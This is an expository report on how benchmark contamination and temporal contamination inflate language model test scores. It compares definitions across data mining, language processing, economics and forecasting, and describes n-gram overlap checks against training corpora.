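# Temporal contamination and benchmark contamination in language model evaluation: definitions, overlap and detection

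## Two ways a test score can be inflated

Benchmark contamination and temporal contamination can each raise a language model's test score above what its ability would earn. Benchmark contamination means that the test items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. Temporal contamination occurs when a tester asks a model to predict an event as of a past date, but the model was trained on text written after that date, which may reveal the outcome. People confuse the two because both involve a model having the answer beforehand. But the model gets the answer in a different way in each case, and a remedy for one may not fix the other.

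### Training and the training cutoff

A language model learns to produce text from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train it in stages. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples from across the internet over weeks or months. In post-training, they refine it with smaller specialised datasets and by rewarding good outputs. New text can enter at either stage.

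The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered training. Developers publish one for most models. The reference page for one recent model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, gives June 2026; the company released the model on September 1. The page also gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The two dates can lie months apart. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5 the reliable date is February 2025, while a help page, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, puts the end of the training data at July 2025. For contamination the later date is the one to use, since a patchy knowledge of spring 2025 is still knowledge of spring 2025. (Stated cutoffs are also sometimes wrong.)

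### Benchmarks, backtests and live tests

A benchmark is a set of test items with agreed answers that anyone can use to score a model. Leading models score over 90% on MMLU, a widely used collection of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists contamination as one reason such scores give limited insight into real-world performance.

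Forecasting is harder to test, because the answer should not exist yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal procedure, which is to ask about events that have not happened, collect the predictions, wait, and score them. The wait can last months or years, so researchers usually run a backtest. They ask the model to forecast past events with known outcomes, using only what people knew at an earlier date, called the as-of date. The day the outcome became known is the resolution date. For example, a tester in 2026 might ask a model to forecast, as of January 2023, the probability that a certain country enters a recession by the end of that year. The as-of date is January 2023, and the resolution date is in early 2024, when the growth figures come out. The tester can score the forecast the same day it is made, because the outcome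 is already known.

Instructing a model to answer as if it were January 2023 does not undo its training on newspapers from 2024.

A live forecasting test avoids this by collecting forecasts first and then waiting for the answers. The best-known one is *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which uses only questions that have no known answer when forecasters submit their predictions. It releases 1,000 questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a Democrat will win the 2028 US presidential election. Others come from templates filled in with data series, such as whether the monthly number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. For the template questions, forecasters give probabilities at horizons from a week to ten years.

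The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. The comparison extrapolates from human forecasts last collected in 2024, so it becomes less reliable every month. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a similar result from a second live test, run by the forecasting site Metaculus. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a gap well within the noise (p = 0.935). Remembered outcomes could explain equally good results in a backtest, but they cannot explain these live results, whatever else might be wrong with them.

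### The Brier score and AUC

Most forecasting tests use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that then happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Had the event not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.64. Lower is better. The score for a whole set of questions is the mean, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, points out. The rule is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really hold.

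AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Perfect sorting gives an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

### What the definitions cover

Benchmark contamination is an unintended overlap between training data and test data, which *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) simply calls contamination. The definition has to include close copies as well as exact ones, because a reworded or translated question still reveals what is on the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) proposes counting a case if keeping the test item private would have prevented the exposure, however little the wording matches. It cites a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters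 (adjustable numbers), to the level of GPT-4.

Temporal contamination occurs when a model is evaluated as if at a past date but has information from after that date. It is also called temporal leakage or lookahead bias, and its formal definition varies by field. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) calls the resulting forecasts "accurate but illegitimate". In an example from *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), a researcher gives a model a 2021 statement by the committee that sets US interest rates and asks what the statement implies about inflation. Prices rose sharply in 2022, so a model trained on that year's commentary can answer from memory without inferring anything from the statement.

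*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) depicts the mechanism as a fork, in which later events both settle the outcome of the forecasting question and cause people to write about what happened. A model that trains on this writing picks up information about the outcome, even if the question itself appears nowhere in its training data. The questions at risk are those that resolve after the as-of date and before the training cutoff.

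Even a little of this information can distort a score. Suppose a model would forecast a 40% chance of a recession without it, and the recession happens. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If a trace of later news moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score improves to 0.09. Halving the error gives three quarters of the improvement that certainty would have brought, whatever the starting forecast, because the score squares the error. Zhang and Stadie call this a double benefit. It means that a model can fail to state the outcome when asked and still have a badly inflated backtest score.

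Finally, memorisation means that a model has stored particular training content and can reproduce or use it. It is a property of the model alone, whereas the other two terms describe a relation between a model's training and a test.

### Two questions, four cases

A test score can be inflated if the training data included the test item (benchmark contamination), later text that reveals the outcome (temporal contamination), or both. The examples below assume a model with a training cutoff of June 2026.

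| | No later text revealed the outcome | Later text revealed the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Test item not in training** | *Neither.* A question written in October 2026 about protests in Niger in January 2027 | *Temporal contamination.* A question newly written in 2026, with an as-of date in January 2023, about whether a country entered recession in 2023 |
| **Test item in training** | *Benchmark contamination.* A school maths problem published with its answer | *Both.* A prediction-market question whose resolved page was in training |

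The Niger question is uncontaminated because neither the question nor its outcome existed when training stopped. Any skill the model shows on it comes from legitimate knowledge, such as how often protests there have risen by a tenth in the past.

School maths gives the clearest example of benchmark contamination. GSM8K is a public set of school maths problems with solutions, and web crawlers can easily find copies. A model trained on a problem and its solution can give the answer without working it out. This is not temporal contamination, because the answers don't depend on an as-of date and later news can't reveal them.

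The training data contain the growth figures and the press coverage of them, but not the recession question itself, which nobody wrote until 2026. A search for the question's wording therefore finds nothing, and the question looks clean by the usual test. The same problem occurs outside economics. Angulo and colleagues describe a test in which a model must predict, from historical evidence, which gene causes a disease. If the model's cutoff falls after the discovery of the gene, the model can retrieve the answer instead of predicting it.

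A resolved prediction-market page contains the question, the odds people gave, and the outcome. Paleka and colleagues mention a question, open on the site Manifold since May 2023, about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. In July 2025 two models reached gold-medal scores. The training data of a model trained into 2026 may well include the question, the bets and the news.

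The crawl date affects whether a market page includes the outcome. Pages for the 2028 presidential election already exist, with a question and a probability but no outcome. A model trained on one has seen the test item without the answer, which is a mild form of the case in the lower left of the table. This exposure can still distort a comparison with human forecasters, because the model may be copying their odds.

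Both questions in the table are about training. A model that can search the web during the test could also find the item or the outcome online, and its training cutoff would not prevent this.

### What new questions and deletions cure

Benchmark contamination has several standard remedies. Testers can write new items, such as GSM1k, a set of maths problems that people wrote by hand to match GSM8K in style and difficulty without sharing any of its content. Testers can also keep the test set private from the start, or developers can delete test items from the corpus before training. Each remedy moves an item from the bottom row of the table to the top.

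Evaluators can rewrite the recession question from scratch, keep it private and remove every copy of it from the training data, but the data will still contain information about the recession. The central claim of Angulo and colleagues' classification is that a private test set prevents only direct contamination. Temporal contamination remains because the leaked information is a fact, which has no fixed wording for a filter to match.

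To delete the outcome from the training data instead, developers would have to find the statistical releases, the news reports, the company accounts that blame a bad year on weak demand, and every later history that mentions the downturn in passing. This is laborious for one question. For a backtest of several hundred questions, it comes close to deleting everything written after the as-of date, which means training a different, date-limited model, as some researchers do.

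The easier approach is to leave the model unchanged and choose events that resolve after its training cutoff, but this works only for a while. Karger and colleagues give the example of a question about whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023, which resolved on January 1, 2024. It is a fair test for a model whose training stopped before the end of 2023, but it can't test forecasting in a model trained through 2024. Keeping a question private can protect a maths problem from contamination, but not a forecasting question, because later models train on news of the outcome.

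### Where memorisation comes apart from both

It is tempting to treat contamination as memorisation under another name. The two often go together, but each occurs without the other.

A model can be trained on test items and later forget them, so their presence in the training data may inflate its score only slightly. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions four times into the training data of a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model. Accuracy on those questions rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After normal training continued for 13% of the remaining time, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about two points.

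Models do not always fully forget test questions they saw in training. *Train Once, Answer All*, a 2025 replication, found that questions inserted 144 times still had a statistically significant effect after further training on five times the text that a common rule of thumb prescribes for a model of that size. An overlap between training data and test data therefore shows that inflation is possible, but its size still has to be measured.

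A model can also memorise a test item without scoring much better because of it. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, split a labelled test set in two and included one half in pretraining. Before training the model on the task itself, they measured memorisation as how much better it filled in blanked-out words from the half it had seen. After training it on the task, they measured exploitation as the difference in its performance between the two halves. The two measures do not always rise and fall together. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, exploitation depended on factors such as model size and when the items appeared in training.

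Models also memorise text that appears in no test. Many can recite the Gettysburg Address, for example, but this inflates their scores only if someone builds a test from it.

The reverse case, in which a model knows an outcome but cannot reproduce any sentence that reported it, matters most for backtests. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. Models that could not have known the answers still reached an AUC of up to 0.64 from general associations between eras and growth, so 0.5 was the wrong baseline. Six of seven modern open models did better than a family of date-limited models on the same questions. The data show that these six could tell strong years from weak ones, but do not establish whether they knew individual quarters. A model can pick up such a coarse pattern from many documents without being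 able to quote any of them. A tester who asks it to recite the press release may therefore get nothing back, even though its forecasts for those years will still lean toward the correct answer.

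## What different fields call these problems, and how they define them

Data miners, language researchers, economists and forecasters each named these problems in their own way. "Leakage" and "contamination" can each mean either problem. The definition matters in practice because a tester who defines contamination as shared text will search only for shared text.

### Leakage in data mining and science

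*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (what the model has to predict) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The definition depends on what counts as legitimate. For example, a bank that wants to predict which loans will default may use a customer's income, but not the number of calls from its own debt collectors, because those calls start after the customer has stopped paying.

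When the target lies in the future, legitimacy is mostly a matter of time. The usual name for the rule is the "no time machine" requirement: a model may use only what someone could have observed before the outcome. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which is about predicting students' results from the logs of online course software, gives a formal version. If τ(r) is the date of a record r, then a prediction made at time t may depend only on the records

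{ r : τ(r) ≤ t }

Another rule, which is easier to break, is that the date filter has to come before any other processing. Suppose a teacher wants to predict in week 4 who will fail, and uses the number of clicks each student made in the first four weeks as a share of their clicks over the whole term. The numerator only includes clicks from the first four weeks, but the denominator also includes clicks from the rest of the term, so a student who dropped out in week 6 has a suspiciously high share.

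A backtest of an ordinary language model reverses this order. Training condenses the whole corpus into the model's parameters before the model is told to answer as of January 2023, so by then there are no dated records left to filter.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. In their case study on predicting civil wars, complex models had appeared to beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, by a wide margin. The advantage disappeared after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks.

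Their taxonomy groups eight types of leakage under three headings, and the types closest to this report's two problems fall under different headings. Duplicates, where the same data appear in both the training set and the test set, come under a failure to separate the two sets. Temporal leakage, where a model that should predict the future is tested on data older than some of its training data, comes under a test set that doesn't match the scientific claim. The distinction makes sense because a researcher can train a model on data from 2024 and test its predictions for 2023 even when the two sets have no rows in common.

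In software engineering, "temporal leakage" has a narrower meaning. *A taxonomy for detecting and preventing temporal data leakage* covers predictions of whether a build, an automated run that compiles and tests a program, will succeed. Its three types of leakage are direct encoding of the outcome, measurements that depend on running the build, and other information from the future. An engineer can fix these faults by finding and deleting the affected columns of the dataset, but a pretrained language model has no such columns to delete.

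### Contamination in language processing

Language researchers mostly say "contamination", and at first they usually meant text shared between the training data and the test. Cheng and colleagues recount that the developers of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were among the first to raise the problem. The developers searched the training data for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or word pieces, that also occurred in test items. This definition is convenient because a computer can apply it without running the model.

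Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, showed how much it can miss. They trained two open models on translated test sets and then gave them the English originals. Training on a French translation of MathQA, a set of maths problems, raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on the English version from 42% to 95%. Spanish MMLU raised its score on English MMLU from 64% to 81%. (They drilled the models on the translations on purpose, so these numbers show what translated test items can do, and say little about how often it happens.)

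Yao and colleagues conclude that the common definitions are "memorisation-based", meaning that a model counts as contaminated if it has memorised particular pieces of text. They propose a "generalisation-based" definition instead, under which a model is contaminated if it has acquired knowledge of the test that does not generalise, whether from the original items, a translation or a summary. Such a model can answer the benchmark question but does poorly on an easier variant of it.

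The label "memorisation-based" does not quite fit n-gram definitions, which depend on whether the training and test data share text, even if the model has retained none of it. Memorisation and failure to generalise are both properties of a model. Under the generalisation-based definition, nobody can establish from the training data alone that a model is contaminated, and two models trained on the same data may be classified differently.

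Cheng and colleagues describe a definition from Dekoninck and co-authors under which an overlap that doesn't improve performance is not contamination. In the experiment by Bordt and colleagues, most of the gain from inserted test questions faded with further training. Oddly, this definition implies that the model was contaminated and then gradually became almost clean, although nobody had removed anything from its training data. It seems better to have separate terms for the overlap and its effect on the score, and to call the effect inflation.

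*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) gives one of the broadest definitions of contamination: "any leakage of information that provides a signal for the correct label", even if it helps with only one test item. This includes a paraphrase, an answer without its question, or, if the test is to summarise a book, a different summary of the same book.

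These definitions of contamination exclude general knowledge of language and training on other examples of the same task. Li and Flanigan call the latter task contamination. Whether it matters depends on the claim. For example, training a model to sort other film reviews into positive and negative doesn't undermine the claim that it can do this task, but does undermine the claim that it can do so "zero-shot", without having seen examples of the task.

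Palavalli and colleagues also don't count training on test inputs without their answers as contamination. An older term for this is transductive learning. An unresolved prediction-market page is hard to classify under this rule because it doesn't contain the outcome but does show the crowd's odds, which are a signal for the answer.

The researchers' definitions separate practice from contamination more clearly than their results do. They gave one version of GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, extra training on test items, and another version extra training on an equal number of similar items from outside the test. The two versions mostly scored about the same on summarisation.

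### Lookahead in finance and forecasting

Economists usually use the term lookahead bias when a forecast for a past date benefits from information that came later. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, cite an example from Sarkar and Vafa. When Llama 2 was asked to predict risks from companies' calls with investors in September to November 2019, it mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases. The model's training data included text about 2020, which was enough to cause this without any test item leaking.

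*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of forecasting systems by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), classifies leaks by where the forbidden information is. It defines the information set as everything available strictly before the moment of the forecast, and a forecast is admissible only if it depends on nothing outside that set. In feature leakage, the inputs contain later information. In parametric leakage, the model's parameters contain it because the pretraining data included the outcomes.

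Feature leakage can be subtle. Governments revise their growth figures long after first publishing them, so a backtest that feeds a model today's figures for 2022 uses numbers that nobody had at the time. Arunkumar and colleagues avoid this by giving their forecasting system eleven economic series exactly as they stood on each forecast date. This prevents leakage through the inputs, but not through a language model in the same system whose training data includes how the year turned out.

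Xu and colleagues also use the term "parametric leakage" for two different cases. A model may have learned an outcome from the resolved page of the test question itself, or from a newspaper. Deleting the page would help only in the first case.

Zhang and Stadie have a name for the newspaper route, temporal knowledge leakage, and they divide it by how much the model learned. In answer leakage the model has memorised the outcome itself. In evidence leakage it has absorbed later information that merely correlates with the outcome. They write the resulting forecast as a blend

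p = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and w runs from 0 (no leak) to 1 (the model simply gives the answer). A forecast that moves from 40% to 70% for an event that happened has w = 0.5. The formula assumes that leaked information always pulls toward the truth. That is usually a fair guess, but a false rumour in the training data would pull the other way.

### Two uses of "temporal contamination"

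Arunkumar and colleagues use "temporal contamination" to mean a forecaster's exposure to later outcomes. They call it a temporal form of test-set contamination, in which the outcomes used to score the model appear in text written after the documents it reads.

The phrase also fits benchmark contamination inferred from dates, which Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) study in *Test of Time* (a different Zhang from Zhang and Stadie). They made questions from mathematics and physics papers published between May 2023 and June 2025, and compared each model's accuracy on questions from papers published before and after its training cutoff. They dispute how reliably lower accuracy after the cutoff shows that the older material was in the training data, though researchers often treat it as a sign of this.

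A theorem that a model learned in 2025 was equally true in 2022, so the model's knowledge of it is not in itself a problem. The publication date matters only as a clue to whether the paper could have been in the training data. Zhang and colleagues write of a "temporal signal" for benchmark contamination, which is a better phrase than "temporal contamination" because it treats time as evidence and keeps the problem's usual name. Zhang and Stadie draw the same distinction, between testing whether a drop in performance after the cutoff reveals contamination and measuring how much leakage inflates a backtest.

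### Is temporal contamination a kind of contamination?

Arunkumar and colleagues say yes. So would Kaufman and colleagues, if "leakage" replaces "contamination", since their definition covers any illegitimate information about the target.

Under definitions based on overlap, such as that of Cheng and colleagues, a press report about a recession is not benchmark contamination, because it doesn't overlap with a question that hadn't been written yet. The privacy test of Angulo and colleagues gives the same result, because keeping the question secret would not have kept the recession out of the newspapers.

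Palavalli and colleagues' definition is ambiguous about whether temporal contamination counts. Their opening sentence includes a report of the recession, since it is certainly a signal for the correct label. But they then describe the contaminated part of the training data as a function of the test set, meaning that someone copied, shortened or paraphrased the test items and the result ended up in the corpus. A newspaper article from 2024 is not a function of a question from 2026. Strictly, neither is their own example of a second book summary, which somebody may have written without seeing the test. The generalisation-based definition is just as ambiguous. Knowing that a recession happened in 2023 doesn't help with 2027, so the knowledge fails to generalise, but Yao and colleagues' examples all involve memorising the benchmark itself, in original or altered form.

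One reason for the disagreement is that knowledge of later news is harmless in most tests. In a history quiz, a model that has read about the 2023 recession knows the answer. Palavalli and colleagues likewise treat what a model learned in training as essential to closed-book questions, where it has no documents to consult. The same knowledge becomes a leak only when a tester sets an as-of date of January 2023. A copied test item is a problem with or without an as-of date. This difference is a good reason to keep the two terms separate, even for someone who classes both problems as contamination.

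The last column of the table shows whether each term covers an outcome that a model learned from later news.

| Term | Field | Meaning | Source | Covers later news? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leakage | Data mining | Information about the target that the model should not legitimately have | Kaufman and colleagues | Yes |
| Temporal leakage | Machine learning in science | In a task about the future, test data older than some of the training data | Kapoor and Narayanan | Yes |
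| Temporal leakage | Software engineering | Dataset columns that reveal the result or come from a later time | *A taxonomy for detecting and preventing temporal data leakage* | Only in the inputs |
| Contamination (overlap) | Language processing | Training data and test data overlap | Cheng and colleagues | No |
| Contamination (label signal) | Language processing | Leaked information signals a correct answer | Palavalli and colleagues | Unclear |
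| Contamination (generalisation-based) | Language processing | The model has knowledge of the test that does not generalise | Yao and colleagues | Unclear |
| Task contamination, or prior task understanding | Language processing | Training on other examples of the same task | Palavalli and colleagues | No |
| Lookahead bias | Finance and economics | A forecast for a past date benefits from later information | Ludwig and colleagues | Yes |
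| Training leakage | Economics | Overlap between a researcher's texts and the training data distorts the measured loss | Ludwig and colleagues | Not in the formula |
| Feature leakage | Forecasting | Later information in the inputs | Xu and colleagues | Only in the inputs |
| Parametric leakage | Forecasting | Outcomes in the pretraining data | Xu and colleagues | Yes |
| Temporal knowledge leakage | Forecasting | Later events reach the model through text written about them | Zhang and Stadie | Yes |
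| Temporal contamination | Economic forecasting | The outcomes appear in text written after the model's inputs | Arunkumar and colleagues | Yes |
| Temporal signal for benchmark contamination | Language processing | Lower scores on items from after the cutoff | Zhang and colleagues | No |

### The "no training leakage" condition

Ludwig and colleagues wanted a condition that researchers could use without knowing how a language model works inside. They treat the model as a black box, and ask when its average loss on a sample of texts is a fair estimate of its loss on the whole population of texts that the researcher wants to describe. Their answer is that this holds exactly when

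E [ Σ Dᵣ × ( P(Tᵣ = tᵣ | Dᵣ = 1) / P(Tᵣ = tᵣ) − 1 ) × ℓ(Yᵣ, m(r)) ] = 0

Here r is one piece of text, such as the description of a bill in the US Congress, and the sum runs over all the relevant pieces. Yᵣ is the outcome for that text, such as whether the bill passed. m(r) is the model's prediction from the text, and ℓ is the loss, such as the Brier score, which penalizes error.

Dᵣ is 1 if the researcher's sample includes the text and 0 if it doesn't. Tᵣ is defined the same way for the model's training data, and tᵣ is the actual value of Tᵣ, which the researcher usually doesn't know. E is the expected value, an average over the samples the researcher might have drawn.

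The fraction's denominator is the probability of what actually happened to the text in training (it was included or left out). Its numerator is the same probability given that the researcher picked the text. If the pick carries no information about whether the text was in training, the two probabilities are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the bracket is 0.

As an invented example of what happens otherwise, suppose that half of all bills were in the training data, and that the model's loss is 0.05 on those and 0.25 on the rest, so the true average is 0.15. The researcher collects bills from a popular website that the model's developers also used, so 80% of the sample was in the training data. The fraction is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for a bill that was in training and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for one that was not. The measured loss is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.09, which is 0.06 too low and makes the model look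 better than it is. Ludwig and colleagues compare this to omitted variable bias, the error that arises when a statistical analysis leaves out something that affects the result.

The condition can also hold when the model has seen plenty of the texts. What matters is whether the overlap is related to the loss. (The overlap itself is real enough: in their tests GPT-4o completed some descriptions of bills word for word.)

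Arunkumar and colleagues cite this as the general no-leakage condition. But Tᵣ records only whether one text was in training, and a model can learn the outcome from a different text. Ludwig and colleagues illustrate the condition with an example that shows this problem.

Suppose a researcher has every economics paper published from 2000 to 2020 and wants to predict citation counts from abstracts. She draws her test set at random. The draw doesn't depend on which training data the developers chose, so the fraction is 1 for every paper and the condition holds. Ludwig and colleagues compare this to a randomised experiment, in which random assignment removes confounding.

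The result is correct, but it concerns sampling. In the example with the bills, a random draw would give an average loss of 0.15, which is the right figure for a population in which half the texts were in the model's training data. That figure doesn't predict the loss on next year's bills, because none of them were in the training data.

Now suppose the developers had removed every abstract from the training data but left in the textbooks, reading lists and later articles that discuss the famous papers. Every Tᵣ and tᵣ is 0, so the fraction is still 1 and the condition holds perfectly. But the model has learned which papers became famous, so it may recognise a celebrated idea from its abstract and predict a high citation count. If the researcher wants to know whether an editor in 2005 could have spotted those papers, her score is inflated.

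The same goes for a recession question written in 2026 about 2023. Its text was certainly not in the training data, so it trivially satisfies the condition. Confidential documents, another of their examples, have the same weakness. Unpublished case notes can't have been in the training data, but a local newspaper may have reported the judge's decision.

The formula excludes this problem because Ludwig and colleagues assume that sampling is independent across texts, so a researcher's choice of one text carries no information about whether training included any other. In practice, testers rarely choose texts this way. They tend to pick notable events, which get the most coverage.

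Their practical advice is safer than the formula. For predictions about the future, they recommend using a model whose weights were publicly released on a known date and testing it only on documents published after that date. This blocks both routes for headlines and stock returns, because the return comes after the headline, so neither existed when training ended. It would not work for new documents about old events, so the tester has to check the date of the outcome as well as the date of the text.

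### Later events as a common cause

Zhang and Stadie start from the outcome instead of the test item. Kaufman and colleagues had already suggested causal graphs as a way to look at leakage in 2012; Zhang and Stadie drew one for backtests of language models. Its essential part is two chains with the same beginning:

later events → outcome

later events → text written between the as-of date and the cutoff → model → forecast

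They call the text in the lower chain "bridge" data. The forecast and the outcome agree because the same events led to both, although the forecast doesn't cause the outcome and the outcome doesn't have to cause the forecast. In causal inference, a connection through a common cause is called a back-door path.

The test question appears nowhere in the lower chain, so only removing the bridge data can break it. Zhang and Stadie therefore define the leakage by comparing the deployed model with an otherwise identical model trained without the bridge data. For a frontier model, that comparison model doesn't normally exist. They also point out that a model old enough to be uncontaminated on every question would be too outdated to substitute for the one being tested. Their paper is largely about working without a comparison model, because, as they prove, backtest scores alone cannot determine the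 size of the inflation.

"Clean" therefore means something different in the two kinds of test. A benchmark item is clean if it was not in the training data, whatever its age, and someone with access to the data can check the items one by one. A backtest question is clean if it resolved after the training cutoff. For questions that resolved earlier, there is no list of clean ones to look up. An earlier question may still be harmless, since a model trained into 2026 might have read almost nothing about the number of protests in Niger in March 2023. The date makes the question suspect but doesn't show that anything leaked.

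Each of the two formal accounts works for cases that the other mostly misses. The condition of Ludwig and colleagues works well for the GSM8K maths problems, because a public problem is more likely than a newly written one to have been in the training data, and a sample of public problems will therefore overstate the model's ability. Zhang and Stadie's diagram does not apply to these problems, since no later event determines their answers. The diagram does work well for the recession question, where the condition of Ludwig and colleagues does not.

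Zhang and Stadie's date rule can count a question as clean even when the model has seen information from after the as-of date. Suppose the as-of date is January 2023, the training cutoff is September 2023, and a recession question resolves in early 2024. The rule counts the question as clean because nobody knew the final answer when training stopped. But the model may have read eight months of economic news that a forecaster in January could not have had, including growth figures for the first half of the year. Information can still leak through the lower chain in the diagram, even though the upper chain has not yet reached the outcome.

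Zhang and Stadie count what the model knows in such a case as legitimate. That is reasonable for measuring how well the model predicts events after its training, but too lenient for a claim about what anyone could have predicted in January 2023. Such a claim requires an as-of date no earlier than the training cutoff.

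## What the training data show: text matching and true cutoff dates

The most direct way to check whether a test item was in a model's training data is to search the data for it. Developers can search their own corpora, and outsiders can search the few that developers publish. Searching works fairly well for benchmark contamination but badly for temporal contamination, where the date at which the training text stops is a better clue. That date is harder to establish than a model's documentation suggests.

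### Matching a test item against a corpus

Here is an invented test item:

> A baker sells 14 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in all?

A search for the whole string would miss a copy that differs by one word, so testers usually split the item into overlapping n-grams and search for each one. This item has 23 words, so it contains 16 runs of eight words and 11 runs of thirteen.

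Suppose a tutoring website has the problem as "A baker sells 14 loaves in the morning, and twice as many in the afternoon! How many loaves did she sell that day?" With the punctuation left in, the longest run the two versions share is seven words, so a search for eight-word runs finds nothing. Testers therefore normalise both texts first, usually by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation. The two versions then agree on their first 18 words. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents an open training dataset, also removed very common words and filtered out exam instructions, so that the remaining n-grams would consist of real content.

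Matching with a small n finds more altered copies, but also more chance matches. A local newspaper might report that a clinic "sees nine patients in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon", which shares ten consecutive words with the test item and nothing else. The table compares the item with the tutoring site's near copy, the newspaper sentence, and a paraphrase: "Before noon a baker sold fourteen loaves, and after lunch she sold double that number. What was her total?"

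| Text in the corpus | Longest shared run | Shared 8-grams | Shared 13-grams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near copy | 18 words | 11 of 16 (69%) | 6 of 11 |
| Newspaper sentence | 10 words | 3 of 16 (19%) | 0 of 11 |
| Paraphrase | 2 words | 0 of 16 | 0 of 11 |

The tester also has to decide how much overlap counts. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on GPT-3, called an item "dirty" if it shared even one n-gram with any training document. They set n between 8 and 13 words for most benchmarks, depending on how long the items were. At n = 13 their rule flags the near copy and passes the newspaper sentence. The developers of PaLM, a later Google model, required a match on at least 70% of an item's 8-grams, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024). Their rule passes the near copy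 too, by a single n-gram. (No rule in the table's terms catches the paraphrase.)

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four ways of scoring overlap on 13 benchmarks and seven open models. They judged each method by whether the items it flagged had helped the model. They measured this with the estimated performance gain, which is the model's score on the full benchmark minus its score on the unflagged items. Among n-gram lengths from 8 to 20, 8 worked best on nearly all the benchmarks. Ignoring n-grams that occurred only a few times in the corpus made the check miss contamination. The best threshold varied by model and benchmark.

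Of the four methods, the one that counted only the longest shared run performed best overall. To see why, suppose the corpus in the baker example also contains a different bakery problem that ends "How many loaves does she sell in all?" Those eight words and the ten from the newspaper together cover 18 of the item's 23 words, as many as the near copy does, although neither text contains the problem. But the longest run is 10 words for the two fragments and 18 for the near copy. On GSM8K, where stock phrases such as "to make every square inch of the" are common, the longest-run method was the only one that detected a significant gain.

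For the biggest model in the first Llama family, Singh and colleagues estimated gains of 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. These are correlations, though. Items that appear widely on the web may be easier anyway, and choosing the threshold that gives the clearest gain tends to inflate the estimate.

Brown and colleagues had already encountered the first of these problems. Their check flagged 29% of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the rest. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. They suspected that the flagged items were easier but could not prove it, so they marked the result with an asterisk.

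### False alarms and published checks

The GPT-3 check raised many false alarms. It flagged 94% of DROP, a test of answering questions about a given passage. The researchers found the passages in the matching documents, but none of the questions or answers. A quarter of a German–English translation test also matched, mostly because the corpus had snippets of the same news in only one language.

The researchers limited such alarms when they filtered the training data by ignoring any 13-gram that occurred in more than ten documents, since most of these were legal boilerplate or familiar sayings. When a rarer 13-gram matched, they removed it along with 200 characters on either side. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, but retraining the model would have cost too much. The researchers dropped several benchmarks from the paper because they were almost entirely in the training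 data.

Most of the checks that developers published in 2025 and 2026 still use n-grams. They differ more in what happens after a match:

- **Delete the document.** The team behind *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a training corpus machine-translated into 36 languages, searched for n-grams of 8 to 13 words or word pieces and removed whole documents, but only if the matching n-gram occurred fewer than ten times.
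- **Keep it and compare scores.** *HRM-Text* (2026) sorts test items by how much of their text matches, and tests whether the model does better on the heavily matched ones. For the larger of its two models, DROP showed a significant effect at n = 13 and none at n = 20.
- **Delete it and train again.** For *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), researchers removed every row that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark, 0.13% of 630 million rows, and retrained a model with 1.34 billion parameters from scratch.

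Retraining gives the strongest evidence because it removes the need to guess whether the flagged items were easier, but it is far too expensive for a frontier model. The paper's conclusion that the retrained model "cannot have memorized" the test items is too strong, because the filter would have missed any paraphrases.

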